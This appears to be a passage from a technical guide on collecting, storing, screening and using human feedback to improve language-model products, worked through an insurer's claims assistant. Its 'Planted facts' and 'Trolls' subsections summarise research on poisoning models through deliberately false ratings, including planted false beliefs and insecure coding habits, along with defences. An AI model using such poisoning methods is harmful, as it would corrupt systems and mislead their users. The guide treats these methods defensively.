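When experts barely agree with each other, a model that agrees with them equally well may still be unreliable. At Penda, two models agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.28 and 0.31 against 0.26 for errors in taking a patient's history. But AI Consult cut treatment errors by 19% and 22% according to the models, and by 13% according to the physicians. The physicians' random mistakes may have hidden part of the effect. The models may also have favoured AI Consult's advice because OpenAI made both them and AI Consult. The agreement figures can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

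Agreement also depends on which people a team compares the judge with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, tested one judge on 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had already rated. The judge's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. A vendor who tells the insurer that a judge "agrees with humans" should be able to specify the group it was compared with.

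An LLM judge can also agree well with experts on average but poorly on a particular criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) examines replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three models had an overall kappa of 0.74 with clinicians, but the kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.97 for "No Referral" to 0.34 for "Embellishes".

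Several studies found language models too lenient as judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, marked every AI-written script for a Polish legal exam higher than the examining committee did and missed many of the legal weaknesses the committee had listed. Newer models can also be too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), each of four judges passed more answers in a set of 50 than the stricter of two clinicians did. GPT-5.5 alone wrongly passed 17. Accepting an answer when at least two of the four judges approved still wrongly passed 16, while requiring all four to approve roughly halved the number. One of the other judges alone did about as well as requiring all four to agree, so the choice of judge and the rule for combining verdicts mattered more than the number of judges.

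Judges also have trouble catching errors that the text they grade doesn't show. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that they miss omissions in AI-written clinical notes. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested judges on errors planted in the work of AI agents that use patient records. The judges needed to see the data the records system had returned, because the final answer could hide the error. The insurer's judge would likewise need the policy text to notice a missing 30-day limit.

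Testing an automated judge on human work may not show how well it marks AI output. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, the judge's marks were on average almost identical to those of blind human reviewers. But on a stricter test of whether it could replace the expert who had set the problems, it passed for solutions written by people and failed for those written by language models.

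Suppose the insurer's judge flags 75% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. It would flag 12,000 wrong answers and 9,200 right ones, giving an apparent error rate of 10.6% when the true rate is 8%. The insurer can correct for this by measuring how often the judge errs on the 400 answers its assessor has already graded. But only 32 of those are wrong, so if the judge catches 24, its estimated catch rate is 75%, give or take 15 points.

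The judge is more useful for choosing which answers the assessor reads. About 57 in every 100 flagged answers would be wrong, compared with 8 in every 100 chosen at random. The random audit would still be necessary, because the judge would never flag errors it can't detect.

### Engineers and experts working together

Once an expert has marked an answer wrong, engineers can often see what went wrong by reading its trace, a step-by-step record of what the system did. In error analysis, an engineer reads the traces of the 32 wrong answers from the audit, notes the first step that failed in each, and sorts the notes into groups. She might find that the assistant had fetched an outdated policy in 18 cases, misread the right policy in nine, and guessed at the meaning of a vague question in five. MLflow's *Human feedback* page describes software that attaches experts' and users' comments to traces,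 so that everyone looks at the same case.

For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. They found that teams often gathered evaluation results but couldn't tell whether the prompt, the document search or the model was at fault. Fifteen interviewees described working with domain experts throughout development, and only three were using language models as judges. Many relied on "vibe checks", in which a developer tries the product informally and trusts a gut feeling. The researchers recruited people through professional networks and conferences, so the counts may not reflect the industry as a whole.

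Engineers also learn from incident reports and from watching people work. At Penda, testers of AI Consult found that dismissing one alert could set off another, trapping clinicians in a series of pop-ups. When staff later shadowed clinicians at every clinic, they found that the tool had become too slow to help during a visit because so many people were using it at once. Reviewers grading the advice on paper would have missed both faults. Any employee could also file a safety report, and the quality team checked whether the tool had caused the harm, failed to prevent it, or given a warning that the clinician ignored. The team found no case where the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

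Engineers' judgements can replace experts' simply because engineers are available. Szymanski and colleagues saw this happen during 70.8 hours observing the university team with the teaching chatbot. The team held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts, to improve the criteria for its judge. It then asked experts to rate the chatbot's conversations, so that it could compare their ratings with the judge's. This proved too tedious, because the experts had to read each conversation in full, decide which criteria applied and justify every rating. The developers took over the rating, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how an expert would apply the criteria.

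The experts' influence on the criteria was already limited. They couldn't change the wording during a workshop and see how the judge's scores changed, so they made only minor edits. One said it took her a while to realize that she was evaluating the criteria and not the chatbot. Later, the technical lead suggested that a criterion might not be important if most of the scores on it were perfect. That makes sense for comparing two models, but the insurer would still need to know if a later version of its assistant revealed other customers' medical details, even if the current version scored perfectly on keeping them out of its answers.

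Engineers and the people they build for may disagree about what counts as a fault. One of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees recalled tests in which the technical staff saw a bug while the user was delighted with the result. Companies may also ask experts for advice and not follow it. OpenAI, for example, released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o despite the misgivings of some expert testers.

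The insurer can let engineers do much of the grading if it checks their verdicts against an expert's. Each month, the senior assessor could spend two and a half hours regrading 50 doubtful answers without seeing what the engineers decided. If the engineers keep passing answers that she rejects, they have not learned her standard, and she should go back to grading that kind of question herself.

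## Storing feedback so that it can be traced, used and deleted

The senior assessor can compare her verdicts with the engineers' only if the insurer has kept both, along with the answers they judged and the standard they applied. The insurer needs a feedback record for each reaction, not just a spreadsheet of thumbs-downs. The record should let someone who wasn't there work out what happened, act on it, and erase the record if a customer asks.

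### The fields of a record

The table shows the insurer's record of the burst-pipe complaint. The last column gives a question the insurer could not answer without that field.

| Field | Entry | Question that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 48213 | Which later entries and datasets concern this complaint? |
| Output | "Yes, the policy covers this damage." | What did she object to? |
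| Input and context | "Is a burst pipe covered if the house was empty for 40 days?" The assistant looked up the 2025 home policy. | Did the assistant misread the right document or find the wrong one? |
| Model and prompt version | Assistant 3.2, prompt 14 | Is the faulty version still in use? |
| Display probability | 0.9 | Did this version draw complaints because it was worse, or because it got different questions? |
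| Person and role | Staff code 0417, claims handler | Do ten complaints come from ten people or from one? |
| Reaction | Thumbs-down, "empty over 30 days" | What does she think is wrong? |
| Time | 12 March 2026, 10:42 | Which policy applied that day? |
| Labelling guideline | Version 4: a house is empty if nobody sleeps there | Would an assessor reach the same verdict today? |
| Permissions | Staff notice 2: checking and training within the company; delete text after two years | May the insurer train on this, and how long may it keep it? |
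| Later use | 19 March: assessor confirmed the error. 24 March: engineers replaced the policy document. 2 April: engineers added the question to test set 5. | Did anyone fix the fault, and what else has to change if the insurer deletes the record? |

The context field saved the engineers from needless fine-tuning. The assistant had correctly read the 2025 policy, which allowed 60 days, but that policy was out of date. The insurer should store the document's edition or a copy of the passage, because a link may later open a newer edition.

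The prompt in the table is the set of standing instructions that the insurer sends to the model with every question, such as "quote the policy clause". Engineers can edit those instructions to change the assistant's behaviour without changing the model's version number, so the record needs the version numbers of both the prompt and the model.

The role stored with the feedback should be the one the person was acting in when they reacted. If the handler is also a qualified assessor and later reviews the same answer with the policy open, the insurer should store that verdict as a second entry under the role of assessor.

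### Logging the chance that an output was shown

The display probability is the chance that the system, choosing at random among alternatives, would pick this output or the version that produced it. It does not measure the model's confidence in its answer.

Suppose the insurer was trying out version 3.3 in March. It sent the new version half of the month's 20,000 flood questions, because the engineers had worked on flood answers, and 10% of the other 180,000 questions. Staff gave a thumbs-down to 1% of flood answers and 0.25% of other answers, whichever version wrote them. The new version then got 145 thumbs-downs on 28,000 answers (0.52%), and the old one got 505 on 172,000 (0.29%). The new version's rate is nearly twice as high, although staff found the two equally good on every kind of question, because flood questions made up a larger share of what it answered. An analyst can correct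 this distortion if each record includes the probability that the question would be sent to the version that answered it.

When the system chooses an output, it has to log the probability of showing that output. If the insurer raises the new version's share from 10% to 30% halfway through the month, nobody can tell from the monthly totals which share applied to a particular answer. If a system always shows the same output, the probability is 1, and even complete logs contain nothing about how people would have reacted to an alternative.

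### Datasets, corrections and test questions

The store of records changes every day, so engineers select records from it to make a dataset with a version number, and train on that. Once a model has trained on a version, nobody edits that version, and adding even one record creates a new one. Suppose assistant 3.4 starts rejecting valid claims. If the insurer knows that it trained 3.3 on dataset 7 and 3.4 on dataset 8, its engineers can list the records that differ and read those first.

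An append-only store keeps corrections traceable because people can add entries but cannot overwrite them. Suppose an insurer's assessor marks an answer right in March, the engineers train on it in April, and she changes her verdict to wrong in May after noticing a clause. If the new verdict replaced the old one, it would look as though the engineers had trained on an answer they knew to be wrong, and someone might look for a bug in the training code. If she adds the May verdict as a new entry that points to the March one, anyone can see what the engineers knew in April. The insurer can also count how often its assessors change their minds.

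The team should decide early whether each record may go into training or is reserved for testing. Models tend to do better on questions they trained on, so a test that includes those questions overstates how well the model will handle new ones. Splitting the records at random does not fully prevent this. If three handlers ask about the same burst pipe and two of their records go into training, the third is no longer a fair test. The insurer can avoid the problem by putting all the records from a claim into either training or testing. It must also keep the assessors' answers to test questions out of the documents the assistant searches, or the assistant could look them up.

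The open-source tool MLflow can store much of this. It stores people's comments on traces as "versioned labels", and anyone can run it on their own computers under the Apache 2.0 licence. Its code separates an expectation, which is the answer the system should have given, from feedback, which is a judgement of the answer it did give. The correct rule on burst pipes, written out by the assessor, is an expectation, while the handler's thumbs-down is feedback.

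Databricks, a data company that offers MLflow as a service, publishes an example of the fields in one such label. They include the value, the reason, the source, the times of creation and last update, and the step of the trace the label belongs to, so an engineer can attach a comment to the document search rather than to the whole answer. Two more fields, "overrides" and "valid", let a new verdict replace an old one while keeping the old one on file. Code samples in Databricks' *Label during development* store a human rating with the rater's email address and a language model's score with the model's name, so that the two kinds of judgement can be distinguished.

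The insurer would have to adapt this example. A staff code would reveal less than an email address. The example also has no dedicated fields for the labelling guideline, the permissions or the display probability, so a team that wants to record these has to use the general-purpose metadata field.

### Consent, retention and deletion

The details that help an engineer diagnose a fault can also identify people. The burst-pipe record is about the handler who complained and a customer who may never have heard of the assistant. Removing the customer's name may not be enough to hide their identity. For example, a question about a dentist whose house in a small village burned down in January would identify that dentist to the neighbours.

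The permissions field needs more than a yes or no, because companies rely on different legal grounds for different uses. Consent, which a person can withdraw, is one of several grounds in European law. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google relies on consent when it uses people's audio recordings to improve its services, but on its "legitimate interests" when it uses their chats to improve its models. The insurer should record the legal ground, the permitted purposes and the version of the notice that the person saw. If it told staff in 2025 that it would use their comments to check answers, it should not assume in 2026 that it may train on those comments.

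The insurer can keep some parts of a record longer than others. An ombudsman may overturn a rejected claim after eight months, so the insurer needs the text of the answer for at least that long. After two years it could delete the question, the answer and the comment but keep the date, the version and the verdict, which is enough to chart error rates. Some providers have legal duties to collect and analyse data from the use of their systems, which may limit what they can delete.

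Deletion conflicts with the rule that nobody overwrites an entry or edits a dataset. One solution is to keep the text in a single place and have the log and the datasets refer to it by record number. Once the insurer deletes the text and its backups expire, only the number and a note of the deletion remain, but engineers can no longer rebuild the old dataset exactly.

Deleting a record does not remove its effect on a model that has already been trained on it. Each training example slightly changes many of the model's parameters, and other examples change the same parameters, so the model has no separate entry for the record that an engineer could erase. The surest way to remove the effect is to retrain without the record, starting from a copy of the model that was never trained on it. This may be cheap for a small fraud model but is very expensive for a large language model. One record usually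 has too little effect for anyone to notice, but models can memorize and repeat passages, especially those that occur many times in the training data.

Anthropic tells users in *How long do you store my data?* that it will not use a deleted chat to train future models, but that the data stays in models it has already trained and in training runs under way.

The insurer can use the "later use" field to work out what a deletion request affects. The burst-pipe complaint led to a new policy document and a test question, but no model was trained on it, so the insurer can comply fully by deleting the complaint text and the test question. If the record had been in dataset 7, the insurer would also have to admit that version 3.3 was trained on it and exclude it from the next version's training data.

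### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do with consumer chats

The three companies often revise the help pages that explain their rules. The table gives the rules for personal accounts in early December 2026. It draws on OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the Anthropic page about storage and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, and Google's notice, dated 13 October, with the questions and answers below it, dated 26 October.

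| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it trains on chats | By default on Free, Plus and Pro accounts | If the user allows it | While the "Keep activity" setting is on |
| What opting out stops | Training on new conversations | Future training on old and new chats | Training on future chats |
| What a thumbs rating shares after opting out | The entire conversation, for possible training | The entire conversation, for possible training | The last 24 hours of chats, to improve products and models |
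| How long it keeps data | Temporary chats: up to 30 days | Chats allowed for training: up to five years, de-identified. Rated chats: up to five years | Saved chats: 18 months unless the user changes it. With the setting off: 72 hours. Rated or reviewed chats: up to three years |

Anthropic introduced the five-year retention period fairly recently, when it changed its terms, and said that users who don't allow training would keep the older 30-day period.

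At all three companies, a user who has opted out of training can still share a conversation by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down. The companies have good reason to collect the surrounding messages, because a rating is hard to interpret without them. But someone who marks down one answer may not expect to share a whole day's chats. Google also collects files and data from connected apps that were part of those chats. Anthropic excludes raw content from connected services unless the user copied it into the conversation.

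Opting out has other exceptions. OpenAI may still train on a user's sessions in Daybreak, a programme that gives approved people access for sensitive security work. Anthropic may use chats that it flags for safety review to train the models it uses to enforce its rules. Google may still have people read chats for safety reasons, and its settings don't stop it from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

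Removing the link between a chat and an account can make deletion harder. OpenAI deletes a chat within 30 days of the user's request unless it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account, or must keep it for security or legal reasons. Google keeps chats that its reviewers have read, even if the user deletes their activity, saying that these chats are no longer connected to the account. The separation protects users from curious reviewers, but the company then can't easily find a person's chats to delete them. The insurer could instead replace names with codes and let only one or two people see the list matching codes to names, so that reviewers would see no names but the insurer could still find the records.

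The insurer would be a business customer, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' data by default. But according to the commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic may train on a conversation if an employee of the business rates an answer in it. Administrators of team and enterprise accounts can switch the rating buttons off. The insurer should find out whether the rating buttons in its assistant send data to its own store, its supplier or both, because a handler who reports a bad answer might send a customer's medical history to another company.

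### Project Lily

These policies drew wide attention on 14 September 2026, when the news site 404 Media published an investigation based on leaked documents. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. They read a user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation, and summarize what they think the user wants. They then rate and criticize several responses from ChatGPT. One aim is to reduce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

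The contractors don't see usernames, but Cox found that they sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include past uses of the chatbot and where the person may live. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

OpenAI responded that it first runs the conversations through a version of Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information. It acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through, and it warns in its description of the model that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers. The contractors have instructions to escalate any personal information they come across, but by then they have already read it.

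404 Media also asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI answered only after publication, by pointing to a help page, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). An OpenAI help page had listed improving the model among the reasons for human access since at least June 2026, with an exception for users who had opted out. So OpenAI had disclosed the practice, but on a page that few users are likely to read. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review. Constantin adds that it does so for users who opt in, after removing account identifiers.

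Constantin argues that a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice had already settled when OpenAI had to inform its users. The court ruled that an organization collecting people's data must tell them at that time who will receive it, whether or not the recipient could identify them. On this reading, OpenAI has this duty even if it hides usernames from contractors, but it remains an open question whether a help page is enough to fulfil it. In the United States, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action within days of the report. They allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their chats were and let "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

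If the insurer hires outside reviewers, it can avoid much of this dispute by notifying staff beside the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and notifying customers when they make a claim. It should then store the version of each notice in the permissions field.

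## Screening feedback and choosing the right fix

Not every report the team has permission to use is worth acting on. Some of the insurer's reports are duplicates and some are mistaken, and a company with a public chatbot would also get some meant as sabotage. The team has to screen these out and then decide whether to change a document, an instruction, the model or nothing in response to each remaining report.

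### Duplicates, spam and heavy users

If a handler presses thumbs-down twice because the page is slow, the insurer has stored one complaint twice and should merge the records. If eleven handlers complain about the same answer, it should group the records but keep the count, because eleven separate complaints are evidence that the fault is common. Before training, the insurer should also remove near-identical examples, because they give one question extra weight. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA improved an assistant for its own staff. Removing duplicates cut the training data for one part of the assistant from 761 examples to 685.

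Spam is often easy to spot. A rating that arrives half a second after a long answer appears can't be based on reading it, and forty accounts that send the same comment within an hour probably belong to one person or a program. The team should mark such records as excluded instead of deleting them, so it can restore them if the screening rule turns out to be wrong.

A few heavy users can outweigh everyone else without breaking any rule. Suppose two of the insurer's handlers dislike how the assistant answers questions about fences, and together they send 200 of the month's 664 thumbs-downs. If the team ranks problems by number of complaints, fences come first. If it counts at most five complaints per person on any topic, fences drop to ten complaints, behind a fault that 40 people each reported once. The cap should limit how much one person's reports count in rankings and training, but someone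 should still read a sample of the reports above it, because a handler who files 100 reports may be the only one checking answers against the policy.

### Trolls

In August 2022, Meta released BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot meant to improve by interacting with its users, and worked on protecting it from deliberate sabotage. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta planned to train the model in large batches instead of updating it live, which leaves time to screen the feedback. Ju, Xu and colleagues then tested ways to find trolls, people who give bad feedback on purpose, in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022).

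In one experiment, researchers trained a small model to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using 200 labelled messages. With honest labels, the model's error rate was 4%. It rose to 31% when half the labels came from simulated trolls, who reversed most of theirs. The researchers then trained models on part of the data and checked which of the remaining labels disagreed with the models' predictions. Removing those labels individually reduced the error rate to 19%. Also removing every label from users whose labels disagreed too often reduced it to 12%, because a troll who mislabels one message usually mislabels others. Perfect removal would have reduced it to 8%.

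Nearly half of what the best filter removed was good data. The filters also failed against trolls who wrote subtly unsafe messages and always marked them safe. Without filtering, these trolls caused an error rate of 21%, and most of the filters raised it. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because there were no correctly labelled messages of that kind to compare with.

A year later, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, applied such a filter to 94,428 real thumbs ratings. About 30% of the chatbot's users had been hostile or tried to trick it. A reward model trained on the unfiltered ratings was 80.7% accurate, and filtering raised this only to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 judgements from paid workers gave 88.8%, and combining the two sources gave 89.2%. The comparison somewhat favours the paid workers' judgements, because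 paid workers also supplied the test answers. Still, a team with a limited budget may gain more by buying some careful judgements than by refining its troll filter.

Xu and colleagues also found that much of the feedback in hostile conversations seemed genuine. Paid workers approved of 81% of the replies that users had liked in those conversations, compared with 92% in ordinary ones. Discarding everything from rude users would lose useful reports, since a handler who swears at the insurer's assistant may well be right about the policy.

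More recent methods weight raters differently instead of removing them. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how reliable each rater is and gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree, so a 5–0 vote counts for more than a 3–2 vote. This requires several people to rate the same answers, which rarely happens in ordinary use, so the insurer would have to send selected answers to extra raters.

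Excluding raters judged unreliable can also change the result. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts on whether content was harmful. A team should therefore compare its results with and without each filter before adopting it.

### Planted facts

A single ordinary user's feedback might teach a model falsehoods as well as lower its quality. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), MIT researchers Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues simulated a user who could only write prompts and rate the answers. After they trained a model on a mixture of this user's ratings and ordinary feedback, it chose a false statement about an invented animal in 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a test of general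 knowledge barely changed, so a routine benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

The number of planted ratings mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 planted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time.

These results come from small open models and a simulated training process. The effect was much weaker with a second training method, and it was also weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. In one such test, half of 10,000 ratings were planted, but only 16% of answers contained the falsehood. Insecure programming habits were easier to plant and appeared in 60% of open-ended coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues could not test the safeguards of commercial systems, so their study shows that the weakness exists but not how exposed any particular product is.

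Because the absolute number of bad ratings matters, a team can't rely on honest users to dilute them. Capping how many of one person's ratings enter a training set limits that number directly. The insurer can enforce a cap because every rating carries a staff code, but a public service also has to stop people from opening many accounts.

Corroboration protects the system without requiring the insurer to identify the attacker. The insurer can require a second person or the policy itself to support a factual claim before a rating that endorses the claim is used in training. Accepting only a second person's support would exclude such ratings from the one handler who knows the rules for boats, because no colleague could confirm the claims.

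The team can also hold back unusual items. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes removing or giving less weight to the comparisons that could do the most damage if someone had reversed them. These are the pairs whose two answers differ most in the features the model uses. Even when nobody has attacked, the method removes honest comparisons, which changes what the model learns. Its mathematical guarantees apply to a simplified kind of model. A team with reviewers could have them check such items instead of dropping them. The reviewers could also check ratings that contradict a source document or concern a subject nobody else has raised.

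### Turning expert feedback into a change

Once a report has passed screening, engineers have to translate it into a change. Chen and colleagues set out the options for a model trained on labelled examples. Such training solves

θ̂ = arg min over θ in Θ of Σ L(x, y; θ), summed over every (x, y) in D.

Training picks the model θ̂ with the smallest total loss on a dataset D of inputs x and labels y. The loss L measures how badly a model's output misses the label, and Θ is the set of models that training can choose from. Engineers can therefore change the data (D), the objective (L) or the set of models (Θ).

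Chen and colleagues pair each of these options with both of their types of feedback: general rules (domain-level) and judgements on particular cases (observation-level). The table applies their scheme to a model that scores the insurer's claims for fraud.

| Feedback | Change the data | Change the objective | Change the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-level: "The postcode should not affect the score" | Add generated claims that differ only in postcode and have the same label | Penalize the model if its score varies with the postcode | Set the weight on postcode to zero, if the model is simple enough |
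| Observation-level: "These three claims were genuine" | Add the claims with corrected labels | Make mistakes on claims like these cost more | Add an input that separates them from fraud, such as a police report |

One remark can lead to different changes. In an example from the paper, a lawyer commenting on a model that predicts reoffending says that a certain factor usually matters little. The engineers could generate training cases in which that factor has no connection with the outcome, or penalize the model for relying on it. If the lawyer has only "a general sense of what the model should not do", the engineers first need to find out more, perhaps by asking her to compare pairs of cases.

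Chen and colleagues leave open how to choose between changes that would produce the same model, but they suggest considering how much expert effort each would take. General feedback may require a workshop, while labels on single cases are often quicker to collect. They also set aside the possibility that an expert thinks no model should do the job, but a team running a model has to be ready for that answer.

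### Six fixes for a language-model product

With a language-model product, engineers can also change the documents and the prompt, fixes that the 2022 scheme doesn't cover. The times in the table are rough estimates for a company like the insurer.

| Fix | Speed | Reach | Reversibility | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a source document | Hours | Answers that use the document | Easy | Few, unless it conflicts with other documents |
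| Edit the prompt | Hours, plus testing | Every answer, unless the edit is limited to some users or tasks | Easy | Can harm unrelated answers |
| Add a test case | Minutes | No current answers, but every later release | Easy | Engineers may tune the system to the test |
| Add training examples | Weeks | Similar questions, and often others | Restore the previous model | The model may forget other things |
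| Change a reward signal | Weeks or months | Potentially every kind of answer | Hard if later models inherit the effect | Can create new habits |
| Change nothing | Immediate | None | Easy to reconsider | A real fault would continue |

Prompt edits are convenient but risky, as Anthropic found with Claude Code, its programming assistant. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic told the assistant to keep its final responses to 100 words or fewer. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, according to InfoQ (2026), but broader tests later found a 3% drop in quality, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. Two other changes had also harmed the product that spring, each affecting different users. Anthropic says it had trouble at first distinguishing the resulting complaints from normal variation in feedback. It now requires every prompt change to pass a broad set of tests, according to The Decoder's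 *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.

Changes to a reward signal can be harder to contain. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins so often. While training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and further training spread the habit to other modes, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The habit began with GPT-5.1 and still appeared in early tests of GPT-5.5. OpenAI eventually withdrew the personality and removed the reward.

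Training examples have side effects too, especially as they accumulate. *REPAIR* (2025) compares ways of correcting a model's answers to factual questions, with up to 1,000 corrections. Fine-tuning worked well for small numbers of corrections, but with many, the models forgot other knowledge and the new facts conflicted.

Some failures need no fix, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. For *DAAF* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Tencent reran 83 failed tasks from a simulated telephone company's help desk without changing anything, and 12% succeeded. Engineers should repeat a failed question several times before looking for a cause. But an assistant that gets it wrong in three runs out of ten still has a fault.

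### Whether to try the narrowest fix first

A team that starts with the narrowest fix, meaning the one that affects the fewest answers, limits the damage if it has misjudged the problem and can more easily see whether the fix worked. The narrowest fix may not be the quickest. A one-line edit to the insurer's prompt takes a minute and can affect all 200,000 monthly answers, while checking and replacing a policy document may take a day but affects only answers about that policy.

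Narrow fixes can also leave the cause in place. If the assistant misreads conditions in many policies, a note about one clause doesn't correct how it reads the clauses nobody has reported. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) studies errors language models make when they turn planning problems into mathematics. Local repairs made up from 49% to 82% of the successful repairs, depending on the language model, so the study argues against always preferring them. These figures leave out failed repairs, so they don't give the success rate of local repairs.

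Some faults need more than one change. In Yuan and colleagues' trials, an edit changed the outcome, for better or worse, 11% of the time when made on its own and 31% of the time when other edits were already in place. A team that tries narrow fixes one at a time and discards each one that has no effect could miss a combination that works.

A team needs evidence that a proposed fix addresses the cause of a failure. Yuan and colleagues gave a language model the full trace of each failed task and a list of five possible edits. It picked a suitable edit 41% of the time, barely better than the 37% expected from choosing at random. Its choices fixed 36% of the failed tasks but broke 19% of the tasks that had previously succeeded. A system trained on the results of thousands of trial edits fixed 63% and broke 3%, which was one task out of 31. The insurer's engineers can use the same idea without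 training a system like this. They can apply a proposed fix, rerun the failed question and some that were previously answered correctly, and compare the answers.

Teams may also choose which problem to work on because they know how to fix it. At NVIDIA, an AI judge flagged 140 cases in which the assistant had sent a question to the wrong specialist component, but only 32 were real errors. Together, these errors and badly rephrased questions accounted for less than a tenth of the 495 thumbs-downs, yet Shukla and colleagues concentrated on these two problems. To send questions to the right component, they replaced a large model with a smaller, fine-tuned one that was 70% faster and cheaper to run, but accuracy stayed at 96%. Prompt-tuning, which leaves the model's own parameters unchanged, would not have been enough, because it brought the small model to only 86%.

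A reasonable rule is to start with the narrowest fix that addresses a confirmed cause, then test similar cases that nobody has reported. If those fail too, the team needs a broader fix. Urgent harm justifies an exception. For example, if the assistant starts revealing customers' medical details, the insurer should switch off the whole feature while it looks for the cause.

### Three reports about the claims assistant

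**An outdated policy document.** After the assessor confirms the burst-pipe complaint, the engineers rerun the question ten times with the 2026 policy in place of the 2025 one, and the assistant answers correctly all ten times. Training the model to answer "30 days" would be slower, and the model might keep repeating that figure after the limit changed again. The engineers replace the document, add the question to their tests and search the logs, where they find 60 other answers about empty houses that relied on the old edition. An assessor reviews the claims involved, because replacing the document doesn't correct decisions that staff have already made.

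**A tone complaint from one team.** In May, the insurer gets 46 complaints that the assistant's letters sound cold. Forty come from the eight people who handle claims after a death, and one of them sent 31. Counting at most five complaints per person cuts the team's total from 40 to 14. The engineers ask staff in other teams to rate randomly chosen letters, and most find the tone fine.

The complaint may still be justified, because people who write to bereaved families need a different tone. The head of claims agrees, so the engineers add an instruction only for that team's letters and check that the letters still explain clearly what the insurer will pay. Rewarding warmth in training instead could have changed every team's letters. The model might have learned to soften a rejection until the customer couldn't tell that the claim had failed.

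Eleven handlers in four offices report that the assistant misreads a clause about theft from sheds. The policy pays if the shed was locked or if the thief used force, but the assistant tells staff that both conditions must be met. It had the right text each time, and it repeats the mistake in most reruns. The engineers add a note to the document it searches, explaining that either condition is enough. The note takes an hour to write and affects only questions about this clause. With the note, the assistant answers 19 of 20 new questions about sheds correctly.

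The engineers then try 40 questions about other clauses that join conditions with "or", and the assistant gets 12 wrong. They could add a note to every such clause, but someone would have to check all the notes whenever a policy changed. They decide to fine-tune the model instead, and they ask the assessors to write several hundred correct answers for it to train on. A third of these concern clauses that require both conditions, so that the model doesn't learn that one is always enough. The engineers keep the note about sheds in place until a retrained version can answer the shed questions without it.

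## Training a model on user feedback

To fix the "or" clauses, the insurer's engineers will train on answers that assessors have written. Users seldom provide such answers. When they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, developers don't learn what was good about the answer or what it should have been. The four main methods of training on user reactions are imitating accepted or corrected outputs, training on preferences, building a reward model, and comparing the model's ratings of its own answer before and after it receives the user's next message.

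In the formulas below, x is the question with its context and y is the answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and π(y | x) is the probability that it writes the whole of y in reply to x. Training changes π but not the reference π_ref, which is a copy of the model from before training.

### Fine-tuning on accepted or corrected outputs

In supervised fine-tuning, engineers collect answers worth imitating and adjust the model until those answers become more probable. The loss for one example is

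L = −Σ log π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens yᵢ of the answer.

The loss is small when the model gives each token of the example a high probability. Bad answers don't appear in the formula, so the result depends on which answers the engineers choose.

Each month, 1,184 of the insurer's answers get a thumbs-up, and 80 of those (6.8%) are wrong. That is only slightly better than the 8% error rate among all its answers. Training on the thumbs-up answers would therefore mostly teach the assistant to repeat what it already does, including its mistakes.

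Corrected outputs carry more information because the user has added something the model lacked. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent trains a code-completion tool on what programmers end up writing. When the tool makes a suggestion, the system records the code before and after the cursor. It tracks the gap between them until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, then treats whatever is in the gap as the right answer. A language model trims this to the length of a sensible suggestion, and a checker discards code that contains syntax errors or passwords. In the loss above, x is the code on either side of the gap and y is the trimmed code.

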